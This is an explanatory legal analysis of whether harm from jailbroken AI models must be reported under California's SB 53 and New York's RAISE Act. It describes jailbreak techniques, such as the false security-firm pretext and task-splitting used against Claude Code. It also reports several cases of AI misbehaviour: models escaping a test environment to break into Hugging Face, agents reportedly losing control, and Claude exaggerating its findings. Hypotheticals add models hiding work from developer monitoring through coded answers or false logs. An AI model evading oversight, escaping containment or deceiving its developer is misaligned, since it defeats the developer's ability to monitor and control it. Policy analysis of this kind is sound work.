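# Is misuse through a jailbreak a reportable critical safety incident under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act?

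## What do California's and New York's laws ask of AI developers, and what is a jailbreak?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act cover the general-purpose AI models trained with the most computing power. Both require companies that build these models to report any "critical safety incident" to the state. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's will take effect on 1 January 2027.

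Some people misuse AI models by getting round the protections that developers put on them, which is called jailbreaking. Harm done this way usually does not count as a critical safety incident under California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. The two laws share a definition with four categories. Three apply only after a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and the other applies only where the model itself has deceived its developer. If a swindler jailbreaks a model to write fraudulent messages and takes a few million dollars from his victims, the developer need not tell either state, even if it knows exactly what happened.

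### Safeguards and jailbreaks

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, learns from a vast body of text, and some of what it learns can be used to harm people as well as to help them. Developers try to limit harmful uses with safeguards. They train the model to refuse certain requests, and they run filters that block dangerous-looking messages from the user or answers from the model. They also monitor accounts for patterns that no single message would reveal, and ban users who break the rules. Refusal training changes the model itself, so copies of the model keep it, but the other safeguards work only while the model runs on machines the developer controls. They offer no protection once somebody has a private copy.

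A jailbreak is a way of prompting or using a model that gets it to give help its safeguards should have prevented. It need not involve breaking into anything, since the user typically has ordinary access, often through a paid account. A jailbreak is a safeguard failure, but it doesn't always lead to harm. Researchers look for jailbreaks in order to report them, and many people try them out of curiosity.

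A model can also cause harm without a jailbreak. In July 2026 the AI company OpenAI revealed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during an internal test of their hacking ability. Arnold and Llerena (2026) report in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI's researchers had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, and that the models then left their test environment, seemingly without any express human instruction. No jailbreak was needed because the filters were already off. The incident was also not misuse, which requires a person to set out to do the harm, since nobody was using the models to attack Hugging Face.

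The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by a large international group of researchers, concluded that safeguards had improved and jailbreaks had become harder, but that users could still sometimes obtain harmful answers. Developers therefore have to expect some failures. The strength of safeguards also varies a good deal between developers. In an analysis of SB 53, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) cited tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, which found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking than similar ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. Those tests are more than a year old and are poor evidence about today's models, but a wide gap between developers matters for laws that cover only some of them.

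### Which developers must report, and to whom

California's SB 53 applies to "frontier developers," meaning people or companies that have trained, or begun to train, a "frontier model." A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. If the developer and its affiliates also had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has extra duties. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted text, contains these definitions and the other California provisions described here.

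A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and how it will identify and respond to critical safety incidents. It must also send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model and must report critical safety incidents. These rules cover safeguards against jailbreaks mainly through the framework, where a large developer describes its "mitigations" in advance. The failure of a mitigation does not by itself count as an incident that must be reported.

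In California the reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), normally within 15 days of discovery. In New York they will go to an office within the Department of Financial Services (the DFS office), and the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) sets a normal limit of 72 hours. Both states must also give the public a way to report incidents, though officials must review developers' reports but need not review the public's.

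Both laws exempt incident reports from public records requests, so outsiders will see little of them. From 1 January 2027 Cal OES must produce an annual anonymised summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and the DFS office must do the same from 1 January 2028. In August 2026 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California Assembly, doubted whether any company was complying. This is hard to check from the public record, because a company that has filed nothing may be breaking the law or may have had no incident that meets the definition.

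New York's legislature passed a RAISE Act in 2025, but the state replaced it in March 2026 with a text modelled on California's. The replacement bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeals the 2025 article and defines catastrophic risk and critical safety incident in the same words as California's law, apart from punctuation and the way numbers are written. An analysis of what California's definitions cover therefore mostly applies to New York's too, although the courts of one state do not bind those of the other.

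### The definition of a critical safety incident

Under both laws, any of the following is a critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or the alteration or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to draw out that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

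A model's weights are the numerical parameters set during its training. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model.

This list does not contain the words "jailbreak" or "safeguard". The nearest phrase, "controls or monitoring", is in the deception category, which covers subversion by the model itself. Press accounts sometimes shorten the list. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, for instance, described the California duty as limited to incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. That fairly summarizes three categories but omits deception, the only one that can apply before anyone is harmed.

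Two of the categories rest on a further term, "catastrophic risk", and most of the difficulty lies there. It means a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to one of two results: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property losses and damage above $1 billion. The result must arise from a single incident. And the incident must involve the model doing one of the following:

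- giving "expert-level assistance" with making or releasing a nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evading the control of its developer or user.

So the size of the harm is not enough by itself. A disaster that kills hundreds of people falls outside the term if the model contributed to it in some other way. The condition about human oversight also fits misuse awkwardly, since a misuser is by definition a human with a purpose.

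The laws exclude risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model of any size). They also exclude risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and from harm that a model caused in combination with other software if the model did not contribute materially to the harm. The exclusion for public information could matter a great deal after a jailbreak, because a developer may be able to argue that the model only repeated information that was already public.

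### Does the law cover the model at all?

A developer must report to the state only incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". A company can therefore be a frontier developer because of one very large model and not have to report incidents that involve only its smaller ones.

This condition may exclude many models. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, took under 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan was writing about whether AI companies should pace their work by "pretraining loss", rather than about SB 53. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before the later stages that turn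 it into a usable assistant.

Both laws count the computing operations used in the original training run together with those used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or "other material modifications", so a figure for pretraining alone would not settle whether a model is a frontier model. For example, a model with 7 × 10^25 operations of pretraining and 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning is a frontier model because the total, 1.1 × 10^26, is above the threshold, even though each stage is below it.

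Kaplan's figure seems to be the right kind of count, because it includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage, which is where it was most likely to differ from the statutory count. The evidence for this is second-hand: *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, cites a post on X by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish as confirming it. When a developer makes a new model by training an old one further, the statutory count also includes the old model's operations. McCandlish's clarification, as backslashN relays it, does not show whether Anthropic included them too.

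The other uncertainty is which models Kaplan meant by "most". Vladimir Nesov replied in the same discussion that Kaplan's statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations, and guessed that one of its mid-sized models probably had too. If he is right, SB 53 still covers the Claude models best able to help someone do serious harm. But outsiders can know little about this, as Nesov's own estimates show. He had previously put the training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 operations, which would make them frontier models. After the disclosure, he concluded that some of them were probably below the threshold.

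If somebody jailbroke a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and used its expert help to release a chemical weapon that killed sixty people, the developer would have no duty to report to Cal OES or the DFS office. The death toll would be high enough and the assistance would be of a listed kind, but the model would be below the laws' compute threshold. California's law encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models voluntarily, while New York's reporting section does not.

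Carnegie Endowment had already noted in October 2025 that DeepSeek's models, which are weak against jailbreaks, would fall below the threshold, and that better algorithms could put more capable and riskier models below it too. The California legislature had allowed for some of this by requiring the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting on or before 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered, which they generally cannot do now, but it can only recommend changes. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General change the definitions by regulation, but the final version removed that power. Changing the threshold in California will therefore require a new act of the legislature.

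### Illinois, and the absence of a federal rule

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Legislators modelled it on the California and New York laws, according to Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Arnold and Llerena found that all three laws define a critical safety incident identically, so any gaps in that definition apply in Illinois too. Illinois goes further by requiring large companies to undergo independent audits every year, as ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026) reported. Auditors might find safeguard failures that no incident report would mention.

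No federal statute or court ruling appears to have displaced either SB 53 or the RAISE Act by early December 2026, though the best evidence is indirect. In a press release published on 18 November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), California Governor Gavin Newsom complained that Washington had failed to create any meaningful oversight of AI and recommended strengthening the state's own rules, including by widening incident reporting. The press release is not a legal opinion, and Newsom was making a case against a president he opposes, but he would very likely have mentioned it if Congress or a court had just overridden his state's law. His recommendations are not law, and the definition of a critical safety incident stays as it is until the legislature acts on them.

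Under the two laws, Cal OES and the DFS office may each designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements for reporting critical safety incidents are substantially equivalent to the state's own or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the federal standard then satisfies the state duty by meeting that standard, and breaks state law if it doesn't. New York also requires such a developer to send the DFS office a copy of each incident report when it sends the original to the federal authorities.

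## Does harm done through a jailbreak fit any of the four legal definitions?

Harm done through a jailbreak can be a critical safety incident, but usually only under the catastrophic-risk category, which requires enormous harm. The categories for model weights and loss of control require only one injured person, but they cover events other than an ordinary jailbreak. The deception category requires no injury and might apply where a model helps a user hide from the developer.

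Some of this analysis is published legal opinion. Arnold and Llerena examined the definition in July 2026, but they were writing about the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve a person misusing a model. The rest is inference from the wording of the two laws, which a court, Cal OES or the DFS office could read differently.

### Access to the model's weights, or changes to them

The weights category requires a death or an injury, but the injury need not be serious. If a jailbreak counted as unauthorised access to the weights, developers would have many incidents to report. For example, it would be a critical safety incident if a user jailbroke a model for advice on poisoning a relative and then made the relative ill.

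A jailbreak by prompting almost certainly falls outside the weights category, which seems to be about theft and sabotage. There is an argument for including it, because a model computes every answer from its weights, so a jailbreaker uses them, normally in breach of the developer's terms. But both laws describe the weights as parameters that help turn inputs into outputs, and a prompt is an input. It doesn't change the parameters, and the user who reads the answer learns none of them. The rules on frontier AI frameworks also deal with mitigations for catastrophic risk and the security of "unreleased model weights" in separate items.

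A jailbreak could still be used to steal a model's weights. Somebody might jailbreak an AI agent that works inside the developer's network and get it to copy the weights out. If the theft led to an injury, the developer would have to report it, just as if the thief had used a stolen password.

Abuse of a fine-tuning service is a closer case. Some developers train customised copies of their models on example conversations that customers upload. If a customer uploads examples in which an assistant readily answers dangerous questions, the copy may lose much of its refusal training. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the dispute is over whether the change was "unauthorized".

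Arguably, the customer had permission to adapt the model but not to remove its safeguards. The counterargument is that the developer accepted the files, ran the training on its own machines and delivered the modified model. Both laws also define "deploy" to include making a model available to others for modification, which suggests that customer modification is ordinary business. "Unauthorized" then most naturally describes someone who had no permission to change the weights at all.

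A developer might also argue, less convincingly, that nobody changed the weights, because some fine-tuning methods leave the original parameters alone and train a small set of extra ones. But the extra parameters also come from training and help determine the model's answers, and it would be odd if the duty to report an injury depended on which method an engineer chose.

While the bill was before the California legislature, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations asked for a clear statement that a developer's duties do not extend to models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that September, quotes their letter. The enacted definitions contain no such exemption, so a fine-tuned copy can probably still count as the developer's frontier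 model.

Anthropic (2026) has since proposed different wording in a policy framework written mainly for the US federal government. The new wording would make "unauthorized, deliberate, malicious modification" of weights reportable even if nobody was hurt. The added words "deliberate" and "malicious" concern the person's purpose, so the proposal fits a customer who strips out safeguards better than the current text does, but the change would still have to be unauthorised.

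Under the current laws, a customer who had permission to fine-tune a model probably did not make an unauthorised modification, although a developer could reasonably disagree and report the incident. The argument that the laws cover the modification is much stronger if the customer accessed the service with somebody else's credentials.

### Harm from a catastrophic risk

Misuse fits best under the catastrophic-risk category, and California's legislators plainly had it in mind. The findings at the start of SB 53 mention risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions", while New York's findings refer to catastrophic risks only in general terms. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also included a jailbreak in its evidence of danger. In a classroom exercise at MIT, students got around the safeguards of various chatbots and within an hour had identified four potential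 pandemic pathogens. The chatbots also gave them protocols for making the pathogens and helped them find DNA suppliers that might not screen orders. The exercise is years old and is weak evidence about today's models, but the committee's use of it shows that members had considered people defeating safeguards.

*California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, a summary by the law firm Fisher Phillips, gives "malicious misuse" as an example of a reportable incident. Such misuse can be reportable, but only if it passes several tests.

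The risk must come from something the developer does with the model. This requirement is easy to meet because deployment counts, and letting customers use a model is deployment. The model must also "materially contribute" to the harm. Neither law defines the phrase, but something can contribute to a result without being its only or main cause. For example, a model may have materially contributed to a murder even if the murderer bought the chemicals and released the gas himself.

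The risk must also have been foreseeable. Developers will struggle to deny that misuse was foreseeable, because they have published documents about it. Anthropic's compliance framework for SB 53 covers cyber offence and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for the same fields. The developer need not have foreseen the particular trick that the jailbreaker used, because the definition requires only that the risk was foreseeable.

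The requirement that the risk be "material" is more useful to a developer that does not want to report. If it had tested its safeguards thoroughly before release and found a negligible chance of a jailbreak leading to a mass poisoning, and one then happened, it could argue that there had never been a material risk to materialise. If that argument worked, the developers with the most reassuring safety assessments would have the least to report when their safeguards failed, which the legislature is very unlikely to have intended. A court would probably treat the disaster as good evidence that the risk had been material, although a risk too small to be material can still lead to a disaster.

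### The human oversight condition

The model must also have done something on a short list, which sets very different conditions for weapons and cyberattacks. Expert-level assistance with a listed weapon is enough, even if a person chose the target, asked all the questions and did all the practical work.

Neither law defines "expert-level". According to the committee's analysis, each listed kind of conduct would have required expert knowledge before frontier models existed, so the test is probably whether the user would otherwise have needed an expert. A chemist who jailbreaks a model to tidy up his notes on a nerve agent has probably not received expert-level help. Conventional bombs are not on the list, so jailbroken advice on building one would fall outside the weapons provision even if the bomb killed many people.

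A cyberattack, or one of the listed crimes, counts only if the model itself carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". This provision does not cover a hacker who gets a jailbroken model to write malware and then uses the malware himself, because the model has only written a program. It also does not cover a hacker who lets the model attack a network but approves each step. If he names a target and leaves the model to work overnight, and it wrecks a payments system, the provision probably does apply, because choosing a target at the start is hardly supervision of what follows.

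This produces odd results. Two hackers could jailbreak the same model and each do $2 billion of damage, and the developer would have to report only the attack that the hacker supervised less closely.

Reading "oversight" as responsible oversight, the kind that a developer or an honest user provides, would avoid that result. A criminal's direction would then not count as oversight, so a cyberattack through a jailbreak would satisfy the condition however closely he managed it. The word "meaningful" gives this reading some support. But the condition refers to human oversight without limiting it to particular people, and the drafters named particular people elsewhere when they meant them, as in "frontier developer or user". "Intervention" is even harder to limit to honest people, since a hacker who corrects a model's mistakes is certainly intervening.

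The committee's analysis supports a position between these two. The committee attributes part of the danger to the models' ability to operate "with minimal or no human prompting", which suggests that a bare instruction at the start should not take an attack outside the definition. The most likely reading is that human direction counts whoever gives it, but only if it is substantial. How substantial it must be will remain unclear until a regulator or a court decides a case.

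The list also includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". A jailbreak probably does not amount to such evasion unless the model also does something that nobody told it to do, because the user evades the developer's control while the model does what the user asks. There is some textual support for a broader reading, since a jailbroken model does things that its developer tried to prevent, and the word "or" means that a model could obey its user and still be evading its developer. But if every jailbreak counted as evasion by the model, the limits on the rest of the list would have little effect. The hacker who approved each step of his attack, for example, would be covered merely because he began with a jailbreak.

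Summaries of the laws can obscure these points. The law firm Goodwin shortens the phrase to "evading developer control", which omits the user. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) says that the evasion must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", but the New York bill applies that requirement only to the deception category.

### How much harm, and from how many incidents?

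The harm must arise from "a single incident". If a thousand swindlers each used the same published jailbreak to take $2 million, the losses would total $2 billion, but they would seem to come from a thousand incidents. An attack that spread by itself through many companies would more likely count as a single incident. A gang's campaign against a series of banks over several months could count as one incident or several.

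Both laws define property as tangible or intangible, so stolen trade secrets can probably count towards the $1 billion, but a fall in share prices cannot. The committee's analysis states that lost equity value is not damage to property under the California law, and New York's law has a section headed "Loss of equity". This exclusion matters for cyberattacks because a victim's market value may fall by much more than the cost of repairing its systems.

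The threshold for people combines deaths and serious injuries. If a man made a nerve agent with expert help from a jailbroken model, and the attack killed 12 people and seriously injured 40, there would be 52 victims and the developer would have to report it. If the attack killed 12 and seriously injured 30, the total would be 42, which is too few.

It is less clear that the developer may stay silent about the attack with 42 victims, since the weapon might have killed thousands. The category covers "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", without specifying a minimum amount. On a wide reading, the risk materialises when somebody releases the weapon, and any injury that follows is reportable. This reading would fit the committee's analysis, which explains that incident reports let people identify and reduce potential harms before they become catastrophes. As an example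 of a critical incident, the analysis gives a developer's discovery that its model "helped develop a bioweapon", and it does not mention anyone being hurt.

On a narrow reading, a catastrophic risk materialises only when harm exceeds the statutory thresholds, because the risk is defined as a risk of harm on that scale. If someone risks losing a leg and only bruises it, we would not normally say that the risk had materialised. Arnold and Llerena seem to take this view. They write that the harm required by three of the categories ranges from bodily injury to the full statutory figures for casualties and property, although they do not discuss partial harm directly.

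The narrow reading is more likely to be right. The committee's example is weak evidence against it, because an unreleased weapon may not have caused any harm, and the category requires harm on either reading. According to the same analysis, amendments had narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". A prudent developer would report the attack with 42 victims anyway, but could probably defend not reporting it.

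### The exclusions

If a jailbroken model helped somebody make a weapon such as a nerve agent, the developer's best defence may be the exclusion for public information, particularly if every step of the recipe appears somewhere in the chemical literature. That defence depends largely on what counts as public "in a substantially similar form". The committee's analysis contrasts a search engine, which might point somebody towards facts about deadly pathogens, with a frontier model, which can put such facts together and guide the user through making a pathogen. Facts scattered over many papers are not much like a single set of instructions, and even less like advice on why the user's last attempt failed. The exclusion therefore probably protects a developer whose model repeated a published recipe, but not one whose model taught the user how to carry it out.

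A developer cannot rely on the exclusion by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer, because another foundation model does not count as a public source. The exclusion also concerns only information, so it has little bearing on a cyberattack that the model carries out itself.

A developer that relied on this exclusion would face the awkward question of why it had built a safeguard to block the information if it was harmless. It might have a good answer, because filters block a good deal of harmless material along with the dangerous kind.

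The exclusion for harm involving other software should matter less. Attackers often combine a model with scanning tools, stolen passwords or other AI models, but the exclusion applies only if the frontier model "did not materially contribute to the harm". The main definition already requires a material contribution, so the exclusion seems to add little. That requirement could still prevent reporting when an attacker divides up the work. If he gets a plan from one company's model, code from another's and everything else from ordinary hacking tools, each company can argue that its own part was minor, and perhaps neither will report.

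### Loss of control

Neither law defines "loss of control". The meaning matters because this category requires only one death or bodily injury. If a jailbreak were itself a loss of control, the poisoning of a single relative would be reportable after all.

In ordinary English, a developer whose safeguards have failed has lost some control of its model. The phrase "loss of control" also leaves open who or what must cause the loss, whereas the deception category names the model as the actor. The definition of catastrophic risk includes the words "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", which the drafters could have reused if they had wanted to cover only models that escape human direction. Since they used a different phrase, they may have meant something wider.

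The evidence against treating jailbreak misuse as loss of control is stronger. The committee's analysis follows an earlier edition of the International AI Safety Report in separating malicious use from malfunctions, which occur when a model causes harm even though people are using it as intended. It classes loss of control as a malfunction. It also describes loss of control as models operating in harmful ways "without the direct control of a human overseer", but a jailbroken model usually has a human directing it. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks also list loss of control separately from cyber offence and weapons.

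The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, uses the term similarly. It alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and nuisance laws, so the complaint does not interpret SB 53. But the Attorney General also enforces SB 53, so the usage is some guide to how his office understands the term.

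A wide reading would also undermine the rest of the definition. The legislature required more than 50 casualties before expert help with a chemical weapon becomes reportable under the catastrophic-risk category. It would have had little reason to set that threshold if a single injury were reportable whenever the user had jailbroken the model.

Arnold and Llerena say that loss of control is hard to define. They suggest that it would help to know how much time and effort a developer needed to stop the harm or regain control. By that measure, a developer that can ban a jailbreaker's account within a minute has hardly lost control of its model, so a jailbreak alone is probably not a loss of control.

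A jailbreak can still lead to a loss of control. Suppose a user jailbreaks an AI agent to steal data from a hospital, and the agent, against his instructions, shuts down equipment that is keeping a patient alive. If the patient dies, the developer should report the death, because by then neither the developer nor the user controlled the model. If the user had ordered the shutdown himself, the death would probably not be reportable under this category.

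Loss of control counts in this category only if it results in death or bodily injury. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the category as also including "major property damage", but the enacted text does not mention it. If an agent escaped its user's control and destroyed $900 million worth of data without hurting anyone, the incident would not fit this category, and the damage would fall below the $1 billion threshold for catastrophic risk.

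### Deception by the model

Another law firm's summary, ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*, describes critical safety incidents as model behaviour that causes or "materially risks" death, serious injury or loss of control. This description is too broad, because a risk without harm counts only if the model has deceived its developer.

In most jailbreaks, the user deceives the model, for example by claiming to be a doctor or to need the details for a novel. The category covers only deception by the model against the developer. The Future of Privacy Forum keeps this distinction when it describes "a model deliberately evading developer safeguards". Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* refers only to "deliberate evasion of safeguards", which would describe almost any jailbreak. Someone who relied on that wording would expect developers to report far more than they must.

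But a user can also tell the model to deceive the developer. He might ask it to answer in a private code that the developer's filters will not recognise, or tell an AI agent to log innocent activity while it works on something else. The model would still be deceiving the developer, just as an employee who falsifies records at a customer's request deceives his employer. The definition requires that the model use deceptive techniques to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, but not that it do so on its own initiative.

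The argument against coverage is that the words "to subvert" require the model itself to have that aim. A model that writes in code on request may only be aiming to follow an instruction. Arnold and Llerena observe that deception is notoriously hard to define, particularly if it depends on an AI agent's intentions. They thought the models in the Hugging Face break-in might simply have used every available means to solve their task. A developer could say much the same of a model that was obeying its user.

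The text can be read in the wider sense, more easily for the false log than for the private code. A false log entry misleads whoever checks the log, and that may be the entry's only function. A coded answer could be a game between the user and the model, and the model may have no information that any filter is in place.

The model must also subvert the controls or monitoring of its own developer, so getting past filters that another company had added to its own app would not count. And the behaviour must occur outside "an evaluation designed to elicit" it. That excludes deception found by testers the developer hired to look for it, and perhaps by independent researchers too, since the text does not say who must run the evaluation.

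Last, the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest element to satisfy in the Hugging Face case, because an incident with limited financial harm and no physical injury fell far short of the mass harm in the definition. Most jailbreaks fall even further short. A model that helps a user conceal requests for pirated films does not demonstrate increased catastrophic risk. The hidden work would need to concern something on the statutory list, such as a biological weapon.

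Even then, neither law gives a baseline for measuring an increase in risk. If the developer relied on monitoring in its risk assessment to catch people working on such weapons, and then discovers that its model will help them avoid the monitoring, that looks like a material increase. If the developer already knew this and had allowed for it, it could say that its estimate of the risk had not changed.

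So a developer may have to report one kind of jailbreak that causes no harm, in which the model actively conceals dangerous work from the developer. The developer could reasonably make several arguments against having to report it.

### The four categories compared

| Category | Who must act | Harm needed | Can a jailbreak satisfy it? | Basis for the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Someone who accesses, alters or takes the weights without authority | One death or bodily injury | Not by prompting; arguable if someone abuses a fine-tuning service | Need for actual harm: published opinion (Arnold and Llerena). Prompting and fine-tuning: inference |
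| Catastrophic risk | The model, either by helping a person with a listed weapon, by committing a cyberattack or listed crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property losses, from a single incident | Yes, most easily where the model gives expert help with a weapon | Full threshold: implied by published opinion (Arnold and Llerena). Human oversight and the exclusions: inference |
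| Loss of control | Not stated; probably the model, by acting outside human control | One death or bodily injury | Not by itself; yes if the model then escapes the user's control as well | Difficulty of the term: published opinion (Arnold and Llerena). Application to jailbreaks: inference |
| Deception | The model, against its own developer | None, but the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk | Possibly, if the model hides a user's dangerous work from the developer | Difficulty of the elements: published opinion (Arnold and Llerena). Deception on a user's instructions: inference |

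## How do real incidents come out under the definitions?

None of the real jailbreaks described here would clearly have been a critical safety incident, although criminals, spies and insurgents were behind several of them. The table gives the likely result for four real cases of misuse and two invented ones. It also includes the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which is the best guide to how California officials read the law, although it was not misuse. New York's reporting duty has not yet begun, so the New York results for real cases are hypothetical.

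| Case | Harm | Must the developer report it? | Deciding element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage through Claude Code, 2025 | Break-ins at a handful of organisations, stolen data | No (hypothetical, since it predates both laws) | No sign of a $1 billion loss; people also approved the main steps |
| Data extortion, 2025–26 | Mass theft of personal and payment data | Almost certainly not | Size of the loss, and perhaps the size of the model |
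| Jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | None reported | No | No harm, and no sign that the model deceived its developer |
| Boko Haram's use of chatbots, from 2023 | Attacks with conventional weapons | No | Conventional weapons are not on the statutory list |
| Invented: chemical attack, 60 injured | 60 injuries | Yes, if more than 50 are serious | Number of serious injuries |
| Invented: chemical attack, 12 injured | 12 injuries | Probably not | Number of serious injuries |
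| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 (no jailbreak) | Access to five customer datasets | Cal OES says not, but the deception category is arguable | Whether the deception showed "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

### Espionage through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation that used Claude Code, the company's coding tool. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group tried to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases. Over the next ten days Anthropic banned the accounts as it found them and alerted victims and the authorities.

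The attackers got round Claude's refusal training by falsely claiming to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences, and by dividing the attack into small technical tasks that each looked harmless. Claude then searched networks for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and people intervened at perhaps four to six critical points in each intrusion. They chose the targets, approved the move from scouting a network to attacking it, authorised the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take. In one example from the full report, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

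The campaign took place before SB 53 came into force. Had it applied, the harm would probably have been too small to make the campaign reportable. Anthropic reported no deaths or injuries and put no value on the stolen data. Even if copied secrets count as lost property, the loss from a single incident would have to exceed $1 billion, and a regulator might well treat break-ins at separate organisations as separate incidents.

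The condition about human oversight would probably exclude the campaign too, though this is less certain. Anthropic's announcement called the campaign a large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention", but a heading in its full report reads "AI-driven autonomous operations with human supervision". The heading is closer to the statutory wording, and the details support it. The operators' approvals determined whether Claude attacked a real network and what it took, and a person can make a real decision in two minutes. The operators also had to check Claude's results carefully, because it exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have passwords that did not work. It is hard to call that "no meaningful" oversight, though the conclusion could be different if an operator had approved every proposal without reading it.

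Claude's false claims do not put the campaign in the deception category, because they misled the attackers rather than Anthropic. Anthropic also did not lose control of the model in the sense the law probably intends, because Claude did roughly what its users told it to do.

### Data extortion

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several groups of criminals who stole data and threatened to publish it unless the victims paid. Anthropic suspects they were affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for this kind of extortion. The report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, so SB 53 was probably in force for most of it.

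One operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for passwords and access keys that programmers had left there. The criminals took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers and millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to pressure the company into paying. They also reached an airline's systems, which held tens of millions of passenger records. Another affiliate broke into a software company and used that access to take data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

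The criminals got round account controls partly by theft. One attacker used a victim's stolen AI access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A stolen key gets round a developer's bans because the activity appears to come from a legitimate customer. The attackers may also have used jailbreaks, but that would not change the result under either law, because neither definition depends on how someone got past the safeguards.

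Anthropic may have had no duty to report, regardless of the harm, because the criminals used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, some of which were probably too small to count as frontier models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its larger Fable and Mythos models.

If the models were large enough, the next obstacle would be the $1 billion threshold. For example, if thieves took 5 million card records from one company, the losses would have to average more than $200 a card to exceed it, and a developer could argue that later frauds by people who bought the records were separate incidents. The developer would also find it very hard to add up the losses, since banks, customers and the company would each know only their own share.

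The human oversight condition is harder to apply here than in the Claude Code campaign. Extortion and theft are both listed crimes, but the criminals seem to have made the extortion demands themselves, so the model's own conduct was mainly the theft. Anthropic says people still chose the targets and reviewed the data the AI extracted across the cyber operations in its report. But choosing a victim at the start may not count as meaningful oversight when agents do nearly all the work of a theft.

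A Russian espionage group in the same report automated more of its work, using AI agents to test its malware against security software and rewrite it until it went undetected. The human operator stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. A prosecutor could argue fairly persuasively that the agents had no meaningful human oversight while they rewrote the malware. Even so, the developer would have to report this only if the resulting harm passed one of the statutory thresholds.

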